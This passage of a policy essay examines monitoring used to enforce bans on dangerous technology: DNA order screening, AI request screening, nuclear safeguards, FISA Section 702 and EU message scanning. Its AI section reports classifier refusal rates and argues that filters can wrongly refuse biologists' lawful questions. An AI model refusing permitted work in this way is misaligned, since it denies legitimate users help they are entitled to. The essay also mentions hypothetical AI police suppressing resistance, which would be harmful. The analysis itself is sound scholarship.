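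Real DNA isn't random, though, because related organisms share genes. Most false alarms are therefore likely to affect people who work with harmless relatives of dangerous microbes, such as a student who wants to study a virus that is not on the list. SecureDNA tries to reduce false alarms by not screening for sequences that also occur in unrelated harmless organisms. It can also accept a digital certificate showing that a laboratory has permission to order a particular hazard. The industry has no single false alarm rate because companies use different lists and software, and a rate for all orders would be a poor guide to a virologist's risk of a false alarm.

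Governments have moved slowly towards requiring such screening. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and was due to lower the minimum length screened from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, before the framework had taken full effect, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, which needs approval from the European Parliament and member governments.

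Screening protects people only if nearly all suppliers take part. It weakens as laboratories buy their own desktop machines, unless those machines screen orders too. It also depends on someone already knowing that a sequence is dangerous, so it would work better for enforcing a ban on twelve known viruses than a ban on every virus that might cause a pandemic.

### Screening questions to AI models

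Companies that run AI models can also look for requests that would help somebody make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Their software examines the user's words and often the model's answer. OpenAI's 2025 documentation for its GPT-5 model describes two stages for biology. A fast program decides whether a conversation concerns a sensitive biological topic, and if it does, a slower one judges whether the answer would be dangerous. The first program has to examine everyone's conversations to find the ones that need the second check.

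In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters called constitutional classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It reported that they increased the share of ordinary requests its model refused by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An improved version that it described in January 2026 refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000, and most of the refused requests were presumably harmless.

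These rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. Suppose that 5,000 of a million conversations are about biology. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean 500 refusals, and if they all fell on the biology conversations, one in ten of those would be refused. The figure of 5,000 is invented, but the example shows why a biologist could find a filter obstructive even when its makers report that it rarely makes mistakes.

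A refusal is a much smaller penalty than a visit from an inspector, and the student can still look the answer up in a textbook. But she may wonder whether the company has recorded her as a suspect. Under rules that Anthropic published in 2025, when its safety systems flagged a conversation, it could keep the conversation for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. For someone who cares about intellectual privacy, this is the most intrusive of the four methods, because people often ask an AI model half-formed questions that they would not ask a colleague.

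AI companies have begun to give approved users more freedom. OpenAI's 2025 documentation describes a special access programme for life science researchers at trusted institutions. In February 2026 the company introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work. The ordinary filters might block such work because a defender looking for a weakness in her own network may ask the same question as an attacker.

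These schemes reduce wrongful refusals by asking users for more information about themselves. A professor at a large university can easily show who she is and what she works on. Amateurs, students between courses and scientists whose departments dislike their ideas may have no institution to vouch for them. They might also prefer not to attach their names to their questions, in which case they would rather be refused than apply.

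This screening covers only models that a company runs on its own computers, so it becomes less effective as the models people can download improve.

### How the four methods compare

The table compares the methods. It lists the two AI methods, chip monitoring and request screening, separately because only request screening has to examine what users say.

| Method | What inspectors or software examine | What an innocent person reveals | Known rate of false alarms | When it stops working |
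|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Quantities of material, seals, pictures of storage areas | Plant accounts and the movements of some workers | Guideline of 5% or less per material balance | Inspectors lose access, or the site is unknown |
| AI chip monitoring | Location, power use, network traffic, samples of training | Business activity, and possibly code and data | None, because no treaty system is operating | Ordinary computers become sufficient |
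| DNA order screening | Sequences and customers' identities | What she orders, and her purpose if there is a match | No common rate; higher for work on related organisms | Many suppliers don't screen, or nobody has recognized the hazard |
| AI request screening | Questions and answers | What she is curious about | One company refused 0.05% of all traffic; probably higher for biologists | Capable models run outside the company's control |

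The false alarm rates are not directly comparable. A material balance covers months of work at a whole plant, while an AI company may screen millions of requests a day. The consequences of a false alarm also differ. On these figures, the method with the highest false alarm rate probably discourages lawful thought the least, because it collects no information about what people think.

A government enforcing the virus ban could therefore choose screening DNA orders over screening AI requests where either would be enough. If it used both, it could at least keep the records separate, so that a company checking a DNA order did not also learn what the customer had asked an AI model. Separate records would make it somewhat harder to spot a plotter whose order and questions each looked innocent alone, and officials might be reluctant to accept that.

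### Dangers without a chokepoint

All four methods depend on the dangerous activity needing something scarce, whether enriched uranium, thousands of AI chips, a DNA supplier or a model that only a few companies can run. The nuclear case shows how well this can work. Bostrom notes that 73 years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no non-state group was known to have ever had one. He partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts, but thinks humanity was also lucky that the bombs turned out to be hard to make.

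His easy nukes, which need only glass, metal and a battery, have no chokepoint. There would be no special machine to register and no supplier to screen orders. An AI company could refuse to explain the method, but once it was known, people could learn it from each other. Cryptography that hides a transaction's details from inspectors wouldn't help either, because there would be no transaction to inspect.

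Some technologies fall between enriched uranium and window glass, with a chokepoint that stops most people but not all. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage each remaining person could do. Bostrom points out that a more destructive attack can threaten civilization even if it is harder to carry out. Suppose a chokepoint stopped 99 percent of the 8,000 people in his apocalyptic residual, leaving 80. If each of them killed 10,000 people, 800,000 would die, a terrible loss but far from the end of civilization. If each killed 15 million, 1.2 billion would die, or 15 percent of humanity, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation. To find those 80 people, a government would have to search among eight billion, and it could not use seals or DNA screening to decide where to look.

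## Whether people would trust the limits on monitoring

A government can keep its monitoring narrow where a dangerous technology has a chokepoint. But Daymude and colleagues' model implies that lawful critics will still hold back if they don't believe the monitoring is narrow or will stay narrow. The biology student, for example, cannot look inside the screening company's computers to check how narrow the monitoring is.

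She may suspect that the system records more than officials admit. She may believe them about what it records but wonder who else can use the records, such as the tax office or her university. Or she may trust today's officials completely and still fear what a later government would do with the equipment, or with a file about her that already exists. Publishing the software could settle her doubts about what the system records now, but not about what happens after the next election.

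### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom discusses the fear of a later government more than the others. If a state built a system like the High-tech Panopticon and left it mostly switched off, he writes, it would have created "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. Salon had already used the phrase in 2013 as the headline of an article about a blog post by Julian Sanchez, and Bostrom quotes the same post.

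Sanchez was writing in June 2013 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, after a colleague and a law professor had defended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. He imagines a government that installs compulsory cameras in every home, switches them on only with a warrant, and obeys the law scrupulously for many years, so that nobody has an abuse to complain about. But he argues that the cameras would be hard to remove, and "too potent a tool of control" if they fell into the hands of people who would use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. He therefore asks whether a system's existence gives the state too much power, regardless of how the state currently uses it.

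Such cameras could have a chilling effect before anyone misused them. The warrant would stop an honest officer from watching the student in her kitchen, but she could not tell whether the camera was off.

Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism, because a frightened government might otherwise build a worse one in a crisis. This assumes that the frightened government would leave the careful system's limits alone. In a note, Bostrom lists ways in which a well-intentioned project could go wrong. Someone might subvert it while putting it into practice, or design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly might inspire other systems that lack its democratic safeguards.

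### Structured transparency

Bostrom's main safeguard is structured transparency. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) define it in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* as enforcing preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

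They describe three obstacles. The first, which they call the copy problem, is that anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. The second is that useful facts come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when someone proves her age with a driving licence that also shows her address. An overseer could look at everything and pass on only the relevant fact, but the third obstacle is that somebody then has to watch the overseer. Bostrom's freedom tag has all three problems. Its video would show dinner with friends as well as bomb-making, anyone with access could copy it, and the people checking on the officers would see much of what the officers saw.

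Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts:

- Input privacy lets a computer process data without revealing them to the people who run it.
- Output privacy stops the person who receives an answer from working out the data behind it.
- Input verification shows that the data came from a trusted source.
- Output verification shows that the computer did the agreed calculation.
- Flow governance ensures that nobody can change the rules without the consent of those with a stake in them.

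SecureDNA's encrypted comparison of DNA sequences is an example of input privacy. Doing the same for continuous video from billions of people would be far harder. Trask and colleagues explain that some input privacy methods need heavy computation and others need many messages between computers. They also accept that the copy problem can never be fully solved.

They call the tools "morally agnostic" because a perfectly private system can still serve a bad purpose. Structured transparency can enforce a narrow rule, but someone still has to choose the rule. A government could use the same cryptography to identify people who make a banned virus or people who attend a protest, and in both cases the system would reveal nothing about anyone else.

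### Guardians, deletion, law and audits

Bostrom suggests the system should operate only if several independent parties agree. Suppose three guardians each hold part of a key, and each would mistakenly approve one improper request in ten. If they judge independently, one improper request in a thousand would get past all three. If the same minister appoints all three and they think alike, as many as one in ten could. A later government could therefore defeat this safeguard by replacing the guardians, without breaking any encryption.

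Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens is harder to pack, but it protects unusual people poorly. If 5 percent of the public would find an innocent clip suspicious, the chance of the panel producing the ten votes needed to forward it is about 3 percent, but that chance rises to about 94 percent if 15 percent of the public would. The student's campaign meetings could easily look suspicious to 15 percent of people.

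A government could instead let only software examine the recordings and delete within a day everything the software doesn't flag. A new government would then inherit one day of unflagged recordings instead of ten years of them, so the student could worry less about what she did last year. But the new government could stop the deletion immediately, so she would still have reason to worry about what she does next.

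The law can also forbid officials from using the records for anything except enforcing the ban. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that European data protection law has a similar rule for companies, which cannot freely use data for new purposes. He borrows a distinction between "opacity tools", which keep others from looking into private life, and "transparency tools", which let others process data under certain conditions. Even the European right to privacy, his example of an opacity tool, has exceptions for national security, and a government would almost certainly invoke them to prevent mass destruction.

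Laws may also permit more than people think. Sanchez points out that the law let agencies keep and share evidence of crimes unrelated to intelligence, although the article he was answering claimed that the government could use the content of intercepted messages only for national security. Another law allowed the FBI to demand records "relevant to an investigation". Officials argued that this covered everyone's phone records, since some would probably become relevant to an investigation later. James Sensenbrenner, who helped write that law, said Congress had not intended this.

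Open-source software and public audits would help people check what the system records now. If officials had altered 1 percent of all freedom tags, auditors who tested 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But if officials altered only the tags of 100 campaign organizers in a country of 10 million, the chance would be about 0.3 percent, so the organizers would need a way to test their own tags. Publishing the detection software would also let plotters practise evading it, so a government might show it only to selected auditors, whom the public would have to trust.

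Without audits, the absence of known abuses is weak evidence that none occurred. Sanchez's opponents wrote that critics could not cite a single abuse in twelve years. Sanchez replied that the programme had been too secret for anyone to find one, and that the Justice Department's inspector general had found "widespread and serious" misuse of the FBI's powers to obtain call records.

### Letting citizens watch the watchers

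The science fiction writer David Brin proposed a different answer in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the footage. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, and thought that letting citizens and the authorities watch each other would protect freedom better than trying to keep secrets from the powerful.

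Watching officials would help people learn who uses the records. If the student could see every search an officer made, she would know whether anyone had looked her up. But giving everyone access to the street cameras would also let her professor, employer and neighbours watch her, and people often keep quiet because of those audiences. Schneier objected in 2008 that mutual observation does not make people equal, because only the police officer can arrest the other for what he sees. A government could adopt the useful part of Brin's idea by publishing officials' searches, with the targets' names removed, while keeping the recordings closed.

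### Physical limits and promises

Some safeguards would be harder for a later government to remove than others. A limit is physical if the data never exist, and a promise if somebody has the data and agrees not to use them in certain ways.

| Safeguard | Doubt it mainly addresses | How a later government could remove it | Physical limit or promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that cannot collect other data | All three | Install new equipment | Physical |
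| Encrypted processing | Who can use the records | Change the program or obtain the keys | Physical while the keys stay apart |
| Several guardians | Who can use the records | Replace the guardians | Promise |
| Machine-only reading with deletion | Who can see the records, and old files | Stop deleting | Physical for deleted records, a promise for new ones |
| Legal bar on other uses | Who can use the records | Amend or reinterpret the law | Promise |
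| Open source and audits | What the system records now | Dismiss the auditors | Promise, but people might notice |
| Public access to officials' searches | Who uses the records | Close the logs | Promise, but people might notice |

An IAEA seal has a physical limit: it cannot record a conversation. The freedom tag's camera could not be limited in this way, because if anyone could build a bomb in a kitchen, the government would want to see inside kitchens. The government could then only offer promises about everything else the camera captured.

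### FBI searches of messages collected abroad

Surveillance can spread beyond its promised limits, a problem known as scope creep. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was set up to watch foreigners, and since 2008 it has let American agencies collect their communications abroad without individual warrants. But when a foreign target writes to an American, the American's messages enter the same database, and the FBI can search it for that American by name without asking a judge.

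In an April 2022 opinion, a surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, according to Locke Step in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter. The FBI had searched for people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Concerns about chilling effects apply to people like protesters and political donors. Oversight worked to some extent, since the court found the searches, but the public didn't learn of the opinion until the government unsealed it a year later.

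The FBI's compliance figures later improved. A government fact sheet of March 2026 reported 98.9 percent compliance in its searches for Americans, and the Justice Department's inspector general reported 98.6 percent for the year to April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The inspector general also found that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

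Those percentages may leave out the searches that matter most. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court issued a ruling that was still secret in late October, past its legal deadline for release. According to press reports cited by IBTimes UK, the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons and records that the law has required since 2024. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that auditors cannot review unlogged searches and the annual total does not include them.

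Suppose analysts logged 10,000 searches and broke the rules in 110 of them. The published compliance rate would be 98.9 percent. If they also made 1,000 improper searches through filters that kept no log, the true rate would be about 90 percent, but the published rate would stay the same. The figure of 1,000 is invented because the government has not published the number of unlogged searches.

In April 2026 the House voted to renew Section 702 with monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American and criminal penalties for deliberate violations, but the Senate declined to take it up. Section 702 expired on 12 June, after the House rejected a short extension. Collection has continued because existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, according to Banner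 and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Late that month supporters were looking for a larger bill to attach a renewal to.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Union has been arguing about a system with a much narrower stated purpose. In 2021 it adopted a temporary exception to its privacy rules that let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which critics call Chat Control. It would have let authorities order companies to scan messages, even on services with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read them. Mondaq's *Chat Control* lists the proposed safeguards: approval by a court or independent authority, a limit of 24 months for orders concerning images and 12 months for those concerning grooming, and rights of appeal.

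The temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament refused to extend it. Root.cz's *Chat Control* reports that large companies said they would keep scanning and that the Commission did not officially respond. Mondaq reports that in July 311 members of the Parliament voted against an extension and 228 voted for it, but the EU still adopted a new interim regulation that month. The regulation runs until April 2028.

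By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally taken end-to-end encrypted content out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community. They had not settled whether voluntary scanning could cover previously unknown images and grooming, or whether a judge should have to approve specific targets, and were due to meet again on 8 December. Ken Macon, quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025), disputes the word "voluntary", arguing that the Council's version would reward or penalize services according to whether they agreed to scan.

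This is a weaker example of scope creep than the FBI's searches, because the purpose is still to find child abuse and opponents got encrypted messages removed from the draft. But the duration has grown, and many governments now want to make a temporary exception permanent. The months without a legal basis are also worrying for anyone relying on an expiry date, since companies announced that they would continue anyway.

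People also cannot easily find out how well the scanning works. The Commission has said the software wrongly flags one image in 50 billion, while research by the cryptographer Bart Preneel found error rates of up to 10 percent, especially for pictures showing only a face, Root.cz reports. A parent who sent 100 such photographs could expect ten false alarms at the higher rate and practically none in her lifetime at the lower one. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, more than 600 scientists in December compared scanning messages before encryption to "installing a camera in every living room", a comparison close to the example Sanchez used in 2013. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images, has called such technical objections misconceptions and says scanning only suspects' messages would miss too much.

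### Limits that mostly held

The American census is a more encouraging case. The Census Bureau asks everyone about their household, and an employee who reveals a person's answers can go to prison for up to five years. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists, even though they wanted the lists only to challenge its population counts.

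The Census Bureau's promise of confidentiality failed Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In March 1942 Congress passed a war powers act that let other agencies obtain census records. The bureau had already provided neighbourhood counts that helped the army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 2007 the researchers William Seltzer and Margo Anderson showed that in 1943 it had also given the Treasury Department the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The wartime power ended in 1947. Officials could release the names legally because Congress had changed the law three months after Pearl Harbor, and panic is one of the motives on Sanchez's list.

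For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau began adding random noise to its published tables to keep people from identifying individual households. This method, called differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on what outsiders can learn from the tables, but it doesn't limit what the bureau can learn, because the bureau still has the completed forms.

Arms inspections have a mixed record too. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on the United Nations teams looking for banned weapons in Iraq. The inspectors' access to military sites was tempting to misuse because it was valuable for other purposes. A record of which seals on a uranium store are intact has few other uses. Limits on monitoring are probably safest where the information would be of almost no use to anyone who broke them.

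### Whether safeguards make people speak more freely

In 1995 Eleanor Singer and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether promises of confidentiality make people more open in surveys. They found that the promises improved responses somewhat when the questions were sensitive, but made little difference otherwise. In an earlier experiment, Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz found that elaborate assurances could even make people less willing to take part, perhaps because the assurances suggested that the questions would be intrusive. A long privacy notice on a freedom tag might have the same effect.

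People may respond better to a limit they can check themselves. In one version of a method called randomized response, the respondent tosses a coin that the interviewer can't see. If it lands heads, she says yes whatever the truth is, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly, so nobody else can tell whether her yes is true. But if 60 percent of a large group say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of people would truthfully say yes. In a 2005 review, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomized response produced more accurate answers to sensitive questions than ordinary interviews. A government could use it to learn how many biologists secretly oppose its list of viruses.

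Experiments on being watched by machines have had mixed results. Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast (2021) found that people accepted tracking of their behaviour more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) found that people watched by an algorithm felt less free, complained more and performed worse than people watched by a human. The effect weakened when people thought the algorithm was there to help them improve instead of to evaluate them, but an algorithm that looks for mass murderers is plainly there to evaluate them. Both teams were mainly interested in workplaces, and neither tested whether people kept political opinions to themselves.

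These experiments also do not show what a warrant requirement would do. Warrants and audits might persuade more people that the monitoring was legitimate, but Stoycheff's results suggest that this might not make dissenters more willing to speak.

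## What changes when a ban has no end date

Warrants, deletion and audits limit what officials do with monitoring records, but they don't show whether the ban is still justified. A ban can be wrong from the start, cover too much, or become obsolete when somebody invents a defence. Critics and researchers are the people most likely to notice these problems, and enforcement may have silenced them. The mistakes in a five-year ban end when it expires, but under a ban with no end date they last until somebody persuades the government to correct them.

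### How silence keeps a mistaken ban in place

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be wrong about it. Mill accepted that governments must act on uncertain beliefs, but he thought they could rely on a belief only if people had been free to refute it and had failed. On this view, a government can ban twelve viruses without being certain that the list is right, but it loses its grounds for confidence if biologists are afraid to criticize the list. Mill also argued that the usefulness of an opinion is itself open to dispute, which answers officials who might say the ban is too useful to question.

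Mill also denied that truth always survives persecution. He thought the one advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when circumstances protect it. Permanent, worldwide monitoring might prevent such a time from ever coming. Bostrom has a similar worry about world government. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured one, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

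Rulers who collect more information do not necessarily correct more mistakes. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a Philosophy Now review of the historian's book, describes totalitarian systems in which all information flows to a centre that cannot deal with it, so serious mistakes go uncorrected.

Scientists can also abandon a good idea without any censorship. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer found no bacteria in more than 1,000 stomach biopsies, and most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Each scientist in his model works on whichever of two methods she thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of her contacts. If the better method happens to produce poor results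 early and everyone hears about them, all the scientists may drop that method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would show their mistake. In the model, communities whose members had fewer contacts took longer to agree but more often chose the better method.

An invented example shows how monitoring could have the same effect. Suppose three laboratories test a new vaccine against one of the banned viruses. It works in 60 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for the old one. Each laboratory runs three trials and drops the new vaccine if fewer than half succeed, which happens 35 percent of the time. If the laboratories decide separately, the chance that all three drop it is about 4 percent. If they pool their nine trials and decide together, the chance is 27 percent. If fear of inspectors keeps two of them from starting, the chance that the remaining laboratory drops it is 35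 percent.

Diversity also has a drawback, since laboratories that decide separately are more likely to persist with a vaccine that really is worse. Zollman put "transient" in his title because a community has to agree eventually. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that having fewer contacts helps mainly when the two methods are hard to tell apart. That might well be true of a new and poorly understood defence.

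### How long a mistake would last

Suppose a ban is mistaken and its critics have a 4 percent chance each year of getting it repealed. If that chance stays the same, the average wait for repeal is 1/0.04, or 25 years. If monitoring frightens enough critics into silence that the chance falls to 2 percent, the average wait doubles to 50 years.

Now suppose the ban expires automatically after 30 years. To find how long it lasts on average, add up the chances that it survives to each of those years, which gives

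(1 − (1 − p)³⁰) / p.

The table shows the results for invented yearly chances. The last row represents a country where hardly anyone dares to criticize the ban.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Average duration, no end date | Chance the ban is still in force after 100 years | Average duration with expiry after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 2% | 18 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | 23 years |
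| 0.5% | 200 years | 61% | 28 years |

Halving the chance of repeal adds 25 years to a ban with no end date but only about five to one that expires. An expiry date is most valuable when critics are weakest, because it doesn't depend on them. But the calculation assumes that the legislature doesn't renew the ban and that the ban is mistaken, and an expiry date would also end a sound one.

### An authority that adjusts its policy

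The chance of repeal might also fall over time if the government learns how to discourage its critics. In the second half of their model, Daymude and colleagues let the authority change its policy. The authority tries to limit the total harm to itself from the dissent people express and the punishments it imposes.

The authority can eliminate dissent without punishing anyone if it tolerates none, sees everything, and threatens a punishment so severe that nobody risks it. If every offence carries the same punishment, the severity needed to silence someone is her desired dissent multiplied by her boldness. For a person with a desired dissent of 0.5 and a boldness of 2, a severity of 1 is enough.

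A real authority would not know how bold people were and could rarely impose such a policy all at once. The simulated authority therefore starts with a random moderate policy. In each round, which represents days to weeks, it makes a small random change to its tolerance, surveillance or severity and keeps the change if total cost does not rise.

In the main example, 100,000 people have an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2. The authority begins with little tolerance but cannot enforce its rules, so people say what they like. Strict enforcement would mean punishing most of the population, so the authority relaxes the rules, and by about round 250 it tolerates everything. It then lowers its tolerance in small steps while raising surveillance and severity. People with strong views give up a little dissent to stay within the limit, and a little more each time the limit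 falls. By round 5,000 the authority has suppressed nearly all dissent. That would take about 14 years if a round lasted a day, or 96 years if it lasted a week.

When Daymude and colleagues raised the average boldness to 8, the authority did not find a way to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds and kept trying different tolerant policies. Many more simulations of 10,000 rounds each showed a similar division between suppression and tolerance, at an average boldness of about 1.2 when penalties were proportional to the offence. If enough people are willing to accept punishment early on, the burden of cracking down is too great for the authority. Once most people have given in, the burden is small enough for it to punish the rest severely.

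Speaking out boldly may only delay suppression, however. Daymude and colleagues mention that public anger postponed China's Green Dam filtering software in 2009 and later Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows, but both returned in modified forms.

The simulated authority dislikes dissent for its own sake, which may not be true of a government that only wants to stop people making viruses. The simulation also has no elections or courts, and people's boldness never changes, so the number of rounds does not predict how long the process would take in a real country. But it shows how a series of small changes can add up to a policy that the authority could not have introduced at the start. An expiry date might interrupt that series by making legislators vote on the whole policy instead of the latest change, although the model does not test this.

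### Reasons to accept the chilling effect

A defender of permanent monitoring can accept all of this and still think the alternative is worse, because an attack that killed a billion people would also end their dissent, research and political campaigns. Bostrom expects that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would want much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

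Frightened governments might also use harsher measures than monitoring. Bostrom mentions the possibility of jailing people in advance whenever unreliable signs indicate a more than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. Someone with a 2 percent chance would be 98 percent likely to be innocent, and would presumably rather wear a freedom tag than go to prison.

This strengthens Bostrom's argument for building a careful system before a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful system rules out a harsher one and has a 3 percent chance of leading to lasting tyranny, while a system built in panic has a 25 percent chance. If a crisis is 20 percent likely, waiting carries a 5 percent risk of tyranny, so building early is safer. If a crisis is only 10 percent likely, waiting carries a 2.5 percent risk and is slightly safer.

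Defenders of a ban can also argue that dangerous technology may itself produce tyranny. Scher and colleagues fear that without a treaty, a handful of people could gain control of superintelligence. In a note, Bostrom imagines an AI police force that reliably suppresses all resistance, at a time when robots can replace human workers. Rulers would then depend much less on their subjects' cooperation. If such technology will be developed anyway, refusing to monitor that work would not keep people free.

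### Lasting tyranny and doubtful premises

In *The case for tyranny*, the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) calls the danger of human extinction an important argument for "a pretty intrusive state", and a hard one to answer. But he sees no interesting argument for stopping people from criticizing the government. Even if he is right on both points, close monitoring may discourage criticism that remains legal.

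The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about the state. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader died or when people could see that life was better abroad. A world government would remove the second pressure. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and at 25 percent if only one was left. He acknowledged that these are personal judgements, but they show how much he thought depended on people having other countries to compare with their own or move to.

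Other critics point out that states, not lone attackers, committed the worst mass killings of the last century. A government that had to keep worldwide power would also have reasons to develop dangerous technology itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to build its own. Anyone who took over that institution would also control its weapons.

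Critics also doubt some of the premises, since people who want to kill millions may be rare, incompetent or unable to get what they need. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some groups do want to use them. Neither group killed millions, which suggests that such weapons were still hard to make or use, though a future technology might not be.

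It is also doubtful that restrictions would mostly hold back dangerous work. Research on a banned virus might lead to a vaccine, and the scientists most likely to obey the rules are probably those with peaceful aims. Bostrom favours slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and says that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban that frightened scientists away from vaccine research could prolong the danger from the virus.

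### The numbers that would settle the argument

Much of this dispute depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A government would need to know how likely devastation is without monitoring, how much monitoring would reduce that risk, and how much it would increase the risk of lasting tyranny. It would also have to judge how bad tyranny is compared with devastation, and how much harm everyday self-censorship does.

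Suppose devastation counts as a loss of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of happening this century. Monitoring that removes 80 percent of this risk prevents an expected loss of 8. Suppose it also raises the chance of lasting tyranny by 5 percentage points, tyranny is as bad as devastation, and self-censorship is a loss of 1. Monitoring then adds an expected loss of 6, which is less than the 8 it prevents, so it is worth having. The table changes one of these invented assumptions at a time.

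| Assumption changed | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss added | Is monitoring worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Devastation is 5% likely | 4 | 6 | No |
| Monitoring removes only 40% of the risk | 4 | 6 | No |
| Monitoring adds 1 point of tyranny risk | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as devastation | 8 | 11 | No |

A reasonable person could hold any of these assumptions. Doubling the harm from self-censorship would still leave the first row at 8 against 7, so someone who thinks devastation likely and tyranny unlikely can take the chilling effect seriously and still accept monitoring. But self-censorship also affects the other numbers. It could prolong the high risk of devastation by delaying a vaccine, and make tyranny more likely by silencing opponents of an aspiring dictator.

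The last row depends on how permanent each loss is. Most people could survive devastation in Bostrom's sense and might rebuild within a few generations, so a thousand-year tyranny could do more total harm. If the danger is human extinction, though, extinction could do more harm than tyranny, since even a very long tyranny might end.

Having no end date makes the balance of benefit and harm worse in one respect. If a vaccine removes the danger after 40 years, continued monitoring no longer prevents anything but can still contribute to tyranny and self-censorship.

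### Mapping dangers in advance

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks governments could do more before they consider universal monitoring. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies showing how each depends on others, like the tech trees in strategy games. He compares its users to a good car mechanic, who can't describe every part in detail but knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. Researchers could build the map from patents, expert surveys and computer models, then look for the branches that lead to mass destruction.

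A government with a good map of technology could watch a few branches of research instead of everyone. Ćirković expects critics to say that technology is too complex to map. He replies that people have often wrongly called things impossible, as when Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and that sceptics should have to prove the map impossible. But past mistakes of this kind don't show that the map is feasible. The map could also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can create new ones by producing hazardous information, and a list of the easiest routes to mass destruction would help an attacker. If governments kept the map secret, outside scientists could not correct its errors.

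Ćirković also warns that oppressive surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. The example is fictional, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Bostrom assumes that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If so, doubling their number would raise the risk by about as much. Surveillance that prevented most attacks could therefore reduce the overall danger even if it created more would-be attackers, but ineffective surveillance might increase the danger.

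### Expiry dates and renewal

A government can limit how long its mistakes last by making a ban expire unless legislators renew it. The draft AI treaty makes mistakes harder to correct, because any one member can block changes to its restrictions. But if the treaty had a renewal clause that required a unanimous vote, a single country could end a sound ban.

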